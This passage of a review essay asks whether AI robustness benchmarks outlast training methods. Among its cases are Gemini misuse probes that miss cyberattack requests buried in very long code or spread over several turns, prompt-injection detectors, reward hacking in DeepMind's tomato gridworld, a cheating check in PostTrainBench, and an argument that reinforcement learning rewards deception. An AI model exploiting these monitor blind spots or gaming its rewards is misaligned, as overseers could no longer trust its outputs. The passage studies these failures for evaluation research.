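and the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. The quantity b depends on how much accuracy typically varies between clusters, and it sets how quickly the weight falls as a cluster's accuracy moves away from the average. With k clusters,

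HARMONY = −(1 / ln k) · Σ pᵢ · ln pᵢ

This is the normalized entropy of the weights. It is 1 when all the weights are equal and close to 0 when one cluster has nearly all the weight. The table gives its value for three invented models with the same average accuracy.

| Shares of the questions | Accuracy on each cluster | Average | HARMONY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 90%, 60%, 50% | 76% | 0.56 |
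| 60%, 20%, 20% | 76%, 76%, 76% | 76% | 0.86 |
| 50%, 50% | 96%, 56% | 76% | 1.00 |

The first row's score is low, as intended, because the model does much better on the largest cluster. The scores in the other two rows are harder to defend. A model that does equally well everywhere scores below 1 because the clusters differ in size, even though its average matches its performance on every cluster. A model with a 40-point gap between two equal halves scores 1 because both halves are equally far from the average. Uzunoğlu and colleagues say HARMONY describes how performance is distributed and doesn't measure the size of the variation. They also present it as a supplement to results for each subdomain, which someone worried about a weak group would need.

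They computed HARMONY for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and found large differences between benchmarks. They then removed questions that were very similar to others. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but often changed significantly on PubMedQA, which asks about biomedical research. However, they removed between 5% and 50% of the questions, and more from benchmarks with low HARMONY, so heavier pruning alone could cause larger changes. They examine sensitivity to the pruning rate separately, but the main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of HARMONY.

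The evidence that HARMONY descends from robustness research is mixed. Uzunoğlu and colleagues cite the papers behind group DRO, WILDS, ImageNet-V2 and the accuracy line, but wrote none of them. They call their work "adjacent in spirit" and explain that the older studies concern whether a model stays reliable when the data change, while HARMONY concerns whether an average represents the parts of one fixed benchmark. They also discuss item response theory, a psychometric approach that models questions by their difficulty and usefulness, as a separate way to make evaluation cheaper. Statisticians knew long before Waterbirds that averages can hide subgroups. Robustness research probably helped make this concern familiar in machine learning, but HARMONY does not strictly descend from worst-group accuracy.

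### Probes that missed attacks in long prompts

Developers of language models also use small classifiers to catch misuse. One kind, the probe, uses the model's internal representation of a prompt to estimate whether the request is harmful. It needs very little extra processing because the model already computes that representation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

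Most of the probes were trained on short prompts and conversations, then tested on much longer inputs. The long attacks contained a harmful request placed before, after or within a large amount of code. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The multi-turn attacks started innocently and became malicious over several messages.

The table gives error rates in percent. The last three rows show the probe the researchers selected for further work, followed by two Gemini models instructed to classify the prompt.

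| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 0.0 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 1.2 |
| Selected probe | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.4 | 55.4 | 27.4 | 0.2 |
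| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 0.7 |

The linear probe would have seemed usable if it had been tested only on short attacks, but it missed almost every long attack because it averages its score over all the tokens. If each token of a 100-token attack scores +10 and every other token scores −1, the average is +4.5 in a 200-token prompt but about −0.999 in a 900,000-token prompt, almost the same as the −1 for a harmless prompt.

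Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids this, but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If one harmless token in a million scores high by chance, independently of the others, a 900,000-token prompt has about a 59% chance of containing at least one such token. A similar effect may explain why one probe of this type missed no long attacks but flagged 82.1% of the long harmless prompts. The selected probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, which greatly reduces both kinds of error. It did almost as well overall as the probe trained on long prompts, whose training cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

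The multi-turn failures are harder to explain by length. The probes' training data included synthetic multi-turn conversations, yet the selected probe still missed about a quarter of the attacks. Some of these misses come from the threshold, since Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack. But at the same threshold the probe missed far fewer short attacks, so it was worse at detecting multi-turn ones.

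This study is better evidence of use in industry than most of the academic work in the earlier cases, because its findings guided the probes that Google put into its products. The evidence that its tests descend from robustness research is weaker. In a short discussion of distribution shift, Kramár and colleagues cite work on language from 2007 and on image datasets from 2011 as the classic studies. They also cite a 2020 paper by Hendrycks and co-authors on pretrained language models, but for its finding that pretraining improves robustness, not for the design of their own tests. No one on Kramár's team worked on the image test sets in the earlier cases. The need to test long prompts could easily have arisen from running the product.

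### Prompt-injection detectors that block harmless text

In a prompt-injection attack, someone hides instructions in a message or document to make a language model ignore its original instructions. A detector can screen such text before it reaches the model. Developers usually report a detector's F1 score on test data similar to its training data. This score combines the share of attacks the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) also measures how detectors handle disguised attacks, specialist subjects, unfamiliar formats and harmless text about security.

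The best fine-tuned detector in the study had an F1 of 0.988 on ordinary test data, where it flagged only 1.2% of harmless prompts. It flagged 31.4% of harmless prompts on security-related topics taken from public collections, and 48.1% of those written to be difficult. When the researchers put harmless prompts into unfamiliar formats, such as the structured text that software tools return, it flagged 81.1%. The higher rates come from deliberately difficult prompts, so they don't predict how often the detector would block ordinary users.

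Shire and Kim tried the full range of thresholds on three kinds of detector, but no detector reached an F1 of 0.95 while flagging at most 10% of the security-related prompts from public collections. The lowest average flagging rate at that F1 was 22.6%. One trained version of the best detector assigned an attack probability of at least 0.9 to 32.1% of the difficult harmless prompts.

Extra training on harmless prompts that look like attacks removed nearly all the false alarms on the specially written prompts, but many remained on the prompts from public collections. Mintun and colleagues found the same limit in data augmentation on ImageNet-C. A developer who tested only on the specially written prompts would have missed the remaining false alarms.

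Since wrong labels could have produced some of these false alarms, Shire and Kim had two people independently label 200 of the difficult prompts. They agreed on 199 about whether the prompt was harmless. But almost all the prompts were harmless, so agreement by chance would also be high. The standard correction is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. If one person rejected three prompts and the other four, p_e is 96.6% and κ is about 0.85, the value that Shire and Kim report. Kappa comes from psychological measurement, so this audit has a clear source outside robustness research.

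The design of the wider benchmark is more closely linked to robustness research. Shire and Kim explicitly base it on earlier work on distribution shift and on small changes in wording. They also credit HELM, which tests language models in many situations, and the behavioural tests of Ribeiro and colleagues, which borrow from software testing. However, *PIDS-Bench* doesn't adopt the rule about informed opponents, because its attackers never adapt to the detector.

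### Old mistakes in new benchmarks

One reason to doubt the influence of robustness research is that language-model evaluation often repeated its mistakes. ImageNet-C was released with advice not to train on its test corruptions, yet GSM8K's test problems were public from 2021, and some later models probably trained on them. A 2021 study by Northcutt and co-authors, cited by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, documented label errors throughout machine-learning test sets. Five years later, a widely used coding benchmark still had tests that rejected correct answers. According to Shire and Kim, most evaluations of prompt-injection detectors still report a single score on familiar data. Critics mostly applied the earlier lessons to benchmarks after developers had relied on the results.

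These problems are a serious objection to the idea that robustness research changed normal practice, but less so to the habits themselves, which researchers used to find the problems. The inconsistent tuning that DomainBed exposed and the wrong labels in ImageNet show that image researchers had also been slow to learn the same lessons.

Robustness research found that years of reusing ImageNet's test set had done little visible harm, which may have encouraged complacency about contamination in language models. But researchers had used the ImageNet test scores only to choose between models, and the models had not trained on the test images. A language model can see the test questions and their answers during training, so applying the ImageNet result to language models would underestimate the danger. Zhang and colleagues found the problem by repeating the ImageNet procedure, which was to build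 a new test set and compare scores.

### Survival grades

- Rebuilding a test set and measuring again: in use for its original purpose. GSM1k dates from 2024, but it is the clearest case of descent here, and it confirms the earlier grade of ImageNet-V2's recipe as the ancestor of a current practice.
- Auditing labels: in use for its original purpose in 2026. The connection with robustness research is only a resemblance, so the claim gets little support from it.
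- Looking beneath the average: reused for another purpose. HARMONY assesses how well a benchmark's score represents its parts, whereas worst-group accuracy assesses a model. The newer paper cites the older work but does not present its measure as a version of it.
- Testing safety components under shift: in use for its original purpose, both at Google and in academic research. *PIDS-Bench* acknowledges a partial debt to robustness research, while the Gemini study could have arrived at the same tests without it.

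## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Besides test data and training methods, most of the eight cases left behind a metric, a rule for using the data fairly, or a finding that something did not work. The table compares these outputs, with the four survival grades shortened to "original", "reused", "ancestor" and "history". A grade has a year if its latest evidence dates from 2024 or earlier. Negative findings can't be graded by whether people still run them, so their column describes them instead. A dash means the case has no graded output of that kind.

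| Case | Test data | Metric | Rules of use | Negative finding | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Reused | Original | Ancestor | Augmentation helped mainly where it resembled the test | History, with some doubt about AugMix |
| ImageNet-V2 | Reused | Original, after a repair | Ancestor (2024) | Most methods hardly helped on natural shifts | – |
| ImageNet-A, -R, -Sketch and ObjectNet | Original | – | – | PAR gained about one point on sketches | History (PAR) |
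| Fine-tuning of pretrained models | Reused (the same four sets) | Original | – | Fine-tuning cost CLIP accuracy under shift | Original (WiSE-FT; LP-FT and model soups, 2024) |
| DomainBed and WILDS | Original (DomainBed, 2023) | – | Original | No special method clearly beat tuned ordinary training | Ancestor (IRM); reused (CORAL, 2023) |
| Waterbirds | Original (2022) | Original (2024) | – | High averages hid weak groups, in CLIP too | Reused (group DRO) |
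| Adversarial examples | Original (RobustBench) | Original (AutoAttack) | Original | All thirteen retested defences did worse than claimed | Original (adversarial training); history (hidden gradients) |
| Language-model testing | – | Reused | Original | Some models lost up to eight points on fresh problems | – |

Researchers still use eight of the ten collections of test data in the table for their original purpose. They use the other two, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-V2, for a new one, so none is of historical interest only. The methods have a more mixed record. Of the seven methods or families of methods older than CLIP, only adversarial training still serves its original purpose. Group DRO and CORAL now have other uses, and later theoretical work builds on IRM. PAR, the augmentations developed around ImageNet-C, and the defences that hid gradients are of historical interest only.

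These counts overstate how well the test sets have lasted relative to the training methods. A test set counts as in use if researchers still report scores on it, which only requires running finished models on some images, whereas a method counts only if someone still trains with it. Scores on some test sets still in use, such as ImageNet-Sketch, also no longer mean what they did when the sets were introduced.

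The clearest exception to the pattern is adversarial training, which remained in use alongside its benchmark because data collected from the web can't supply attacks computed for a particular model. Group DRO also spread to more kinds of problem than the Waterbirds benchmark did. WiSE-FT and LP-FT are still used for their original purpose, but they were designed for pretrained models, so the shift to large-scale pretraining didn't test whether they would last. The last row, on language-model testing, shouldn't count as evidence for the pattern. It was included because practices like those of robustness research had appeared there, so it could hardly have shown that they died out.

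### Running a test requires only a model's outputs

A benchmark score usually has the form

score(f) = (1/n) Σ s(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is a test item, yᵢ is the correct answer, and s is a rule for marking the model's answer. The model f enters the formula only through its outputs. It can be a convolutional network, a model that compares images with sentences, or a student clicking on icons, which is why Li and colleagues could compare models with people on LAION-C. The makers of ImageNet-A collected their photographs before CLIP existed, but to test CLIP on them a researcher only has to turn the class names into prompts.

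To use a training method, a developer has to change something inside the model or its training, which only works if the model is built in a particular way. PAR needs an early layer whose features correspond to patches of an image. IRM needs training examples sorted into environments, so a developer who trains on unsorted web data must first decide what the environments are.

Having few requirements also helps explain which methods moved to new systems. Group DRO requires only groups and a loss for each group, and WiSE-FT requires only two sets of weights, one fine-tuned from the other. Language models meet these requirements, and researchers have applied both methods to them. AugMix also requires little more than images it can alter without changing their labels, but it fell out of common use, apparently because web data supplied much of the same benefit. A lasting method has to fit the new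 systems and also solve a problem they still have. This explanation is a hypothesis to check on other cases, since it comes after the fact and rests on about ten methods.

Some tests require more than a model's outputs. AutoAttack relies mostly on the model's gradients, which companies that sell access to private models don't provide. Measuring effective robustness requires an ordinary test set that matches the training data. Outputs are enough to compute any benchmark score but not always enough to interpret it, which caused the problems with most of the test sets above.

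Ease of use explains why a test can last, but not why researchers keep returning to the same one. A broader account comes from Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*. Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, attributes the speed of machine learning to "frictionless reproducibility", which combines three practices:

- Sharing data.
- Sharing code that others can run again exactly.
- Setting challenges, each with a public dataset, a fixed metric, competitors and a leaderboard.

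Donoho argues that shared data, shared code and a common challenge are each necessary. In the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, competitors had common data and a common goal but did not generally share code, so they could not build on each other's work. Much clinical research lacks common data because patient records are private. Researchers who share data and code without a challenge have no agreed score to improve, so their work doesn't attract the same attention. DomainBed and RobustBench fit this account well, since both gave researchers shared data, running code and a score to compare. On Donoho's account, competition makes older methods obsolete but brings an existing test set more users, because each new method needs one to prove itself on.

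### How test sets lose their value

On a saturated test, the leading models score too close together to tell apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 text benchmarks used with language models. They compare the best score on a benchmark, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, and divide the gap by its expected random error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n_eff]

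The saturation index is exp(−R²), which is 1 when the five models tie and approaches 0 as the gap grows. n_eff is the square root of the number of test items, so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results.

Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions and the two scores are 90% and 88%. Then n_eff is 100, the expected error is 4.4 points, R is 0.45 and the index is 0.82, which counts as high saturation. If the formula used all 10,000 questions, the expected error would be 0.44 points, R would be 4.5 and the index would be almost zero.

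Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks, but this count depends heavily on the choice of n_eff. When they used the full number of items instead, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same one of the five saturation categories. Their comparisons between benchmarks are therefore more reliable than the total. Benchmarks with more test items tended to be less saturated. Saturation was somewhat more common among benchmarks older than five years (54.5%) than among those up to two years old (42.9%), but this trend was not statistically significant.

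Saturation differs from stagnation, in which the leading models tie well below the best possible score. A stagnated test can become useful again when a new kind of model arrives. Something similar happened with ImageNet-A once networks became more accurate than ResNet-50. The index can't distinguish the two conditions by itself, because it uses the highest score so far in place of the best possible score.

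Contamination is harder to notice than saturation, since scores on a contaminated test can still vary widely while measuring something other than what was intended. Moritz Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, compares it to an exam for which some students prepared more than others. A worse model can come out ahead because its training data included more material like the test. The problem predates web-scale training. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a review of 107 survey papers on evaluation in machine learning, cites a study which found that 10% of the test images in CIFAR-100 had duplicates in its training set. Removing the duplicates lowered models' accuracy by up to 14% of its former value.

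Rules about training data once limited contamination. Developers who collect data at web scale can unintentionally defeat the purpose of a rule like ImageNet-C's, and outsiders can't check whether this has happened.

Keeping the test items secret solves only part of the problem. Akhtar and colleagues found no difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and advise against relying on secrecy alone. Their sample included only four private benchmarks, so they could have missed even a large difference. But secrecy probably offers little protection against saturation, because it prevents models from memorizing the answers without stopping better models from reaching the top of the scale.

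Test sets also disappear through neglect. In 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, opened a separate track for datasets and benchmarks. In *Benchmarking (in) AI research*, a set of slides about the track, Vanschoren reports that quite a few of its datasets and benchmarks are no longer accessible, often because nobody paid enough attention to hosting them. Since 2025 the track has required hosting and standard descriptions of the data.

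### Why metrics and rules can outlast the data

A metric contains no test items, so a model can't memorize it. Researchers can apply it to new images when the old ones are no longer useful, as CNS-Bench did with the relative corruption error from ImageNet-C. Worst-group accuracy works for birds, satellite images and survey answers. But a metric can depend on assumptions that stop being true. Effective robustness was designed for comparing models trained on ImageNet, and Shi and colleagues had to revise it when models began training on other data.

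A benchmark's ranking of models may also last longer than its scores. Hardt points out that accuracy figures don't carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but rankings often do. Rankings on CIFAR-10 largely agree with those on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, which matches ImageNet in size but contains noisy web images chosen to be as different from ImageNet as possible. When they trained the main architectures of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. On this view, ImageNet-V2 vindicated the original test, since the order of the models hardly changed.

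His evidence for stable rankings comes mostly from models trained on the same data, and he thinks web-scale training threatens this stability. He proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them, to even out differences in their earlier training. This would work for comparing how well models can learn a task, but less well for comparing robustness, because fine-tuning lowers CLIP's accuracy under distribution shift by an amount that depends on the details of the procedure. The results would therefore partly reflect how the models were fine-tuned.

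Rules of comparison assume the least about models. The rule that a new method must beat a carefully tuned baseline applies to any tunable system. Liao and colleagues found that several fields needed it. In recommender systems, a well-tuned older technique beat all the newer ones. In information retrieval, a non-neural method from 2004 beat every neural approach developed through 2019. In adversarial robustness, standard training stopped early matched newer alternatives. The rule has lasted and remains valuable partly because researchers keep breaking it, so its long life isn't evidence that they have learned it.

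Researchers in recommender systems and information retrieval learned the same rule from failures in their own fields, without ImageNet-C or DomainBed. Robustness research produced some of the clearest demonstrations of the rule in computer vision, but a rule this general would probably have survived without them.

### Survivorship: the benchmarks nobody remembers

The ten benchmarks in the table are well known, and a benchmark that nobody uses rarely becomes well known. Their survival therefore does not show how often benchmarks last.

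Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, give a better estimate of how many benchmarks last. They collected 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing from Papers With Code, a website that gathered published results. Only 1,935 of these, or 51%, had results from three or more different dates, which is a low bar for survival. They estimate that the website captured about a third of record-setting results, so some benchmarks that look abandoned probably had other users. Even benchmarks that found users often stopped showing progress early. Of the 1,079 score histories they classified, each with at least five entries over at least a year, about 43% showed steady growth, 35% flattened early and 22% stayed flat before a sudden rise.

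Survival also depends on things other than quality. Ott and colleagues compared 20 popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones, all first used in 2018. Of the popular datasets, 35% had their own leaderboard, compared with none of the unpopular ones, and 50% had a first or last author at a leading company or university, compared with 20%. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, found that datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 dataset uses they studied. They attribute this to success attracting more success, because researchers gain credibility by doing well on a widely recognized test.

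The same study by Koch and colleagues found that, in half of the computer-vision communities examined, at least 71.9% of dataset uses involved a dataset built for another task. In language processing, the figure was 27.4%. Reuse for another task was therefore normal in computer vision, and the "reused" grades for ImageNet-C and ImageNet-V2 don't indicate a special achievement of robustness research. Even this study leaves out complete failures, since it counts only datasets that someone other than their makers had used.

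The best reply to this objection is that the methods in the table, including IRM, CORAL and AugMix, were prominent too. If both columns contain only famous examples, we still need to explain why the test sets did better than the methods. This answers the objection, but it limits the claim to successful benchmarks. Someone deciding whether to build a new benchmark should expect a result closer to the 51%, or worse.

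Researchers also introduce far fewer test sets than methods. Vanschoren counts four papers that introduced datasets and ten that introduced benchmarks among the 1,903 papers NeurIPS accepted in 2021. He uses the figures to show how little credit researchers got for such work. They also mean that many new methods shared a few tests, which would keep some test sets in use for years whatever their quality. A fair comparison would draw test sets and methods at random from the same year and follow both. Neither Ott and colleagues nor Koch and colleagues followed training methods in this way.

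### Causation: did the tests produce the progress?

CLIP produced the largest gain on natural shifts, though it was not built to pass robustness tests. The augmentations developed around ImageNet-C were aimed most directly at a robustness benchmark, and they are now only of historical interest. On this reading, the test sets measured a change that would have happened without them.

Donoho offers the strongest general case for the opposite view. He believes that shared data, code and challenges could have produced many striking improvements with other techniques even if deep learning had not taken off in 2012 or the transformer (the network design behind current language models) in 2017. He notes that challenges had already driven face, fingerprint and speech recognition from poor results to human-level performance before deep learning. He also argues that other architectures could have matched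 AlexNet's gain in the 2012 ImageNet competition.

He presents this as his own opinion about benchmarks in general, and no experiment can test it. ImageNet certainly shaped later networks, but that doesn't show that ImageNet-R or ObjectNet shaped CLIP. OpenAI trained CLIP on a private collection of images, so the model's most important ingredient didn't come from the open exchange that Donoho describes. Hardt, who also credits benchmarks with driving progress, calls their success an observation made in hindsight and not yet a scientific lesson.

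The shifted test sets didn't produce CLIP's robustness, but researchers used them to discover it and trace it to CLIP's training data. They also used the tests to find that fine-tuning reduced this robustness and to develop two working fixes, LP-FT and WiSE-FT. RobustBench played a similar role in adversarial training.

How much the objection matters depends on the conclusion. Continued use is enough to show that the test sets outlasted the methods. But showing that building test sets is a good way to make AI systems more robust requires causal evidence, which the cases provide for fine-tuning and adversarial attacks but not for the largest gain.

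### Selection: ideas that disappear before they become useful

The position paper *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh et al., 2026) makes a different objection. It accepts that benchmarks have worked but considers what is lost by relying on them. It borrows the term "exaptation" from biology, where a trait that evolved for one function becomes important for another. For example, bones from the jaws of early mammals' ancestors became part of the middle ear. Ideas can be exapted too, but only if someone keeps working on them while they look uncompetitive. This is less likely in a field that judges everything by benchmark scores, and the paper calls the resulting loss an "exaptation tax".

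The historical examples show how the tax might work. Researchers proposed neural networks for translation in 1997, but statistical methods dominated the benchmarks until computing power, data and training techniques caught up. In the same period, researchers turned from neural networks to support vector machines, a simpler kind of classifier that scored better on the tests of the time. Lotfi and colleagues also quote Benjamin Recht, first author of the ImageNet-V2 study, who likened machine learning to a huge evolutionary search that leaves out goals that can't be approached in small measurable steps. Recht was commenting on Donoho, and their descriptions are compatible, because the arrangement that speeds progress on a measurable goal can also draw people away from other goals.

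Every idea in these examples eventually succeeded, so the examples show only that benchmarks can delay good ideas. Ideas that researchers abandoned for good because of benchmarks are missing from the record, as are forgotten benchmarks. Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can identify these losses. They compare the situation to conservation, where people accept the case for protecting species without knowing which ones will turn out to matter. They also cite evidence that the range of topics in AI research has stopped widening, but they admit that computing costs and industry influence contribute to this, so it is weak evidence against benchmarks in particular.

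The robustness cases give the objection some support. Group DRO was later used to choose training data for language models, which is the kind of exaptation the paper describes. The method lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds, but it looked worth keeping because Sagawa and colleagues also reported accuracy on the worst group. If average accuracy had been the only standard, researchers might have dropped the method before anyone thought of using it for language models.

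But the same example can also be used to defend benchmarks, since a new test set and a new metric kept research on the idea going. The paper proposes running several standards of evaluation in parallel, so that work can succeed under one while failing under another. ImageNet-C, Waterbirds and the other shifted test sets did this on a small scale in computer vision by adding standards beside ordinary accuracy. A bad benchmark result also doesn't always end a line of research. IRM continued to attract theoretical work after it performed worse than ordinary training on DomainBed and most of WILDS. We can't infer from these cases what happened to less famous ideas that had no test set of their own.

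Lotfi and colleagues reserve their strongest claim for questions such as whether an AI system is aligned, interpretable or safe. They argue that people have to construct the standard for these by deliberation, whereas whether a photograph contains a bird is a matter of fact. Most robustness research deals with factual questions, which is one reason its benchmarks worked as well as they did. Even there the distinction isn't perfectly sharp, since many ImageNet photographs fit more than one class.

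## Whether the pattern holds for other AI safety research

Benchmarks might last less well in safety research outside robustness if, as Lotfi and colleagues argue, people have to decide what counts as safe. Four outputs from 2017 to 2021 provide a small test of the rule that benchmarks outlast methods: one training method, two sets of test environments and one set of questions. Because all four are famous, they can't be used to estimate how often such work lasts, but they could reveal exceptions to the rule.

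### A method that became standard practice

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. For many goals, nobody knows how to write down a suitable reward. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind proposed learning the reward from people's choices. A person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A separate network, the reward model, scores each moment of a clip, and the clips' total scores, R₁ and R₂, predict the choice:

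P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the reward model gives clip 1 a score of 2 and clip 2 a score of 1, the predicted chance that the person picks clip 1 is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to assign higher probability to the choices people actually made, while the agent learns to earn a high score from it. A simulated robot trained this way learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons.

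Developers of language models later adopted the procedure, having people compare pairs of written answers instead of clips. It needed little change because it requires only outputs that a person can compare and a model that can be trained on a score. Researchers applied Group DRO and WiSE-FT to language models for a similar reason.

The method also makes AI systems more useful, which gave companies a commercial reason to keep it, so its success doesn't show that it made those systems safer. The reward model also learns what people approve of, which may not be good work. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI's summary of a July meeting, reports Chris Cundy's argument that reinforcement learning rewards deception wherever the judge can't fully check the work, because convincing the judge is then easier than doing the job.

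### Two sets of test environments

DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds, also from 2017, pose eight safety problems in small grids where an agent moves from square to square. The agent collects a visible reward, while a hidden score measures how well it does what the designers wanted. In one grid the agent should water tomatoes, but it can also step onto a square that makes every tomato look watered. An agent that stays there earns a high reward and a low hidden score. The two standard agents DeepMind tested did not solve the grids satisfactorily.

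In OpenAI's Safety Gym (2019), simulated robots reach goals, press buttons and push boxes while avoiding hazards. Each task has a reward and a separate cost for touching hazards, and the agent has to

maximize the expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d

where d is a limit set by the tester. OpenAI's researchers found that a simple approach, which raises a penalty whenever the agent exceeds the limit, respected the limit more reliably than an algorithm designed for such constraints. DomainBed later gave a similar result for domain generalization.

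Using these environments takes almost as much work as using a training method. To get a score on Safety Gym, a researcher normally has to train an agent in it by trial and error, whereas a pretrained language model can answer a list of questions immediately. Fewer researchers therefore had a reason to use the environments after the move to pretrained models. Safety Gym does have at least one descendant in reinforcement learning, Safety-Gymnasium (2023), which rebuilt it on newer software.

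The hidden score also resembles the design of a newer benchmark, PostTrainBench, which Maksym Andriushchenko presented at the Seoul workshop. In PostTrainBench, an AI agent gets a base language model and a computing budget and must improve the model by further training. Since an agent could download a better model and pass it off as its own, a second check tests for cheating, and a run that fails it gets only the base model's score. The workshop summary doesn't connect the two designs.

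### TruthfulQA: a popular test whose meaning changed

TruthfulQA (2021) has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Lin, Hilton and Evans built it to test whether language models repeat such errors. At first, larger models tended to do worse, apparently because they had learned human misconceptions more thoroughly. The test therefore seemed to measure a problem that scale would not fix.

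The trend then reversed, and according to *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a post co-written by two of the test's makers, the most generally capable models now often score highest. The multiple-choice version also had a flaw. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the question, using only clues in the wording of the answers.

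Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) responded with a new version in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, and they recommend a form with only two possible answers. That did not remove the problem. *Judging by the Cover* describes a simple statistical classifier that also doesn't see the question. It distinguishes true from false answers in the two-answer form by six surface features, such as word count, the amount of hedging and whether the answer opens with a negation.

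The original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA survives partly as data in Stanford AIMS's *TruthfulQA-MC*, which preserves the answers of 150 models from an old public leaderboard and lists the benchmark as not saturated. Room for higher scores is little reassurance, because a test can have it and still reward the wrong thing.

### Survival grades

- Learning from human preferences: in use for its original purpose. It still teaches models goals that people can recognize but not easily specify, although the models are now very different.
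- AI Safety Gridworlds: ancestor of a current practice at most. Checks hidden from the agent remain useful, but their descent from the Gridworlds is unproven, and the evidence about current users is too thin for a firm grade.
- Safety Gym: ancestor of a current practice as of 2023, through Safety-Gymnasium.
- TruthfulQA: in use for its original purpose as of 2025, after a repair that was only partly successful, and reused as a record of older models' answers.

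Of the four outputs, the training method has lasted best, so the pattern does not hold here. How well they have lasted depends more on how much they require of a model than on whether they are benchmarks or methods.

### How the Safetywashing study measured capability

TruthfulQA's reversal raises the question of whether higher scores on safety benchmarks show safer models or just more capable ones. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues tested this with 26 chat models and 27 base models, which have not had chat training. The title refers to presenting improvements in capability as improvements in safety.

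They first made a table B with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then found PC₁, the weighting of the benchmarks along which the models differ most. The capability score of model i is

scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

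This single number captured 70.8% of the variation among chat models and 78.3% among base models. Ren and colleagues then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and each safety benchmark, which compares the order of the models on the two. With n models and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80% in the study's notation.

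For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treat values below 40% as low. The table gives some of their results, with every safety score oriented so that higher means safer. The language results are for chat models, and the vision results use ImageNet accuracy instead of the capability score.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
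|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong | 97.9% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| PGD on ImageNet | Adversarial changes to images | −41.8% |
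| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability. WMDP's correlation was negative because a model that knows less biology gets a higher safety score. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly notes that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 can help design weapons.

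The result can depend on the metric. Among measures of calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while RMS calibration error had only 20.1%. The Brier score includes a term that shrinks as accuracy rises. With two possible outcomes, this term is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for a model that is 95% confident and right 95% of the time, and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for one that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but the second one's Brier score is about five times worse.

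### Why robustness was their example

Ren and colleagues write that researchers usually choose safety problems either by starting from theories about future risks or by patching flaws in current systems. Robustness to distribution shift is their example of patching, and they warn that problems chosen either way may depend largely on general capability.

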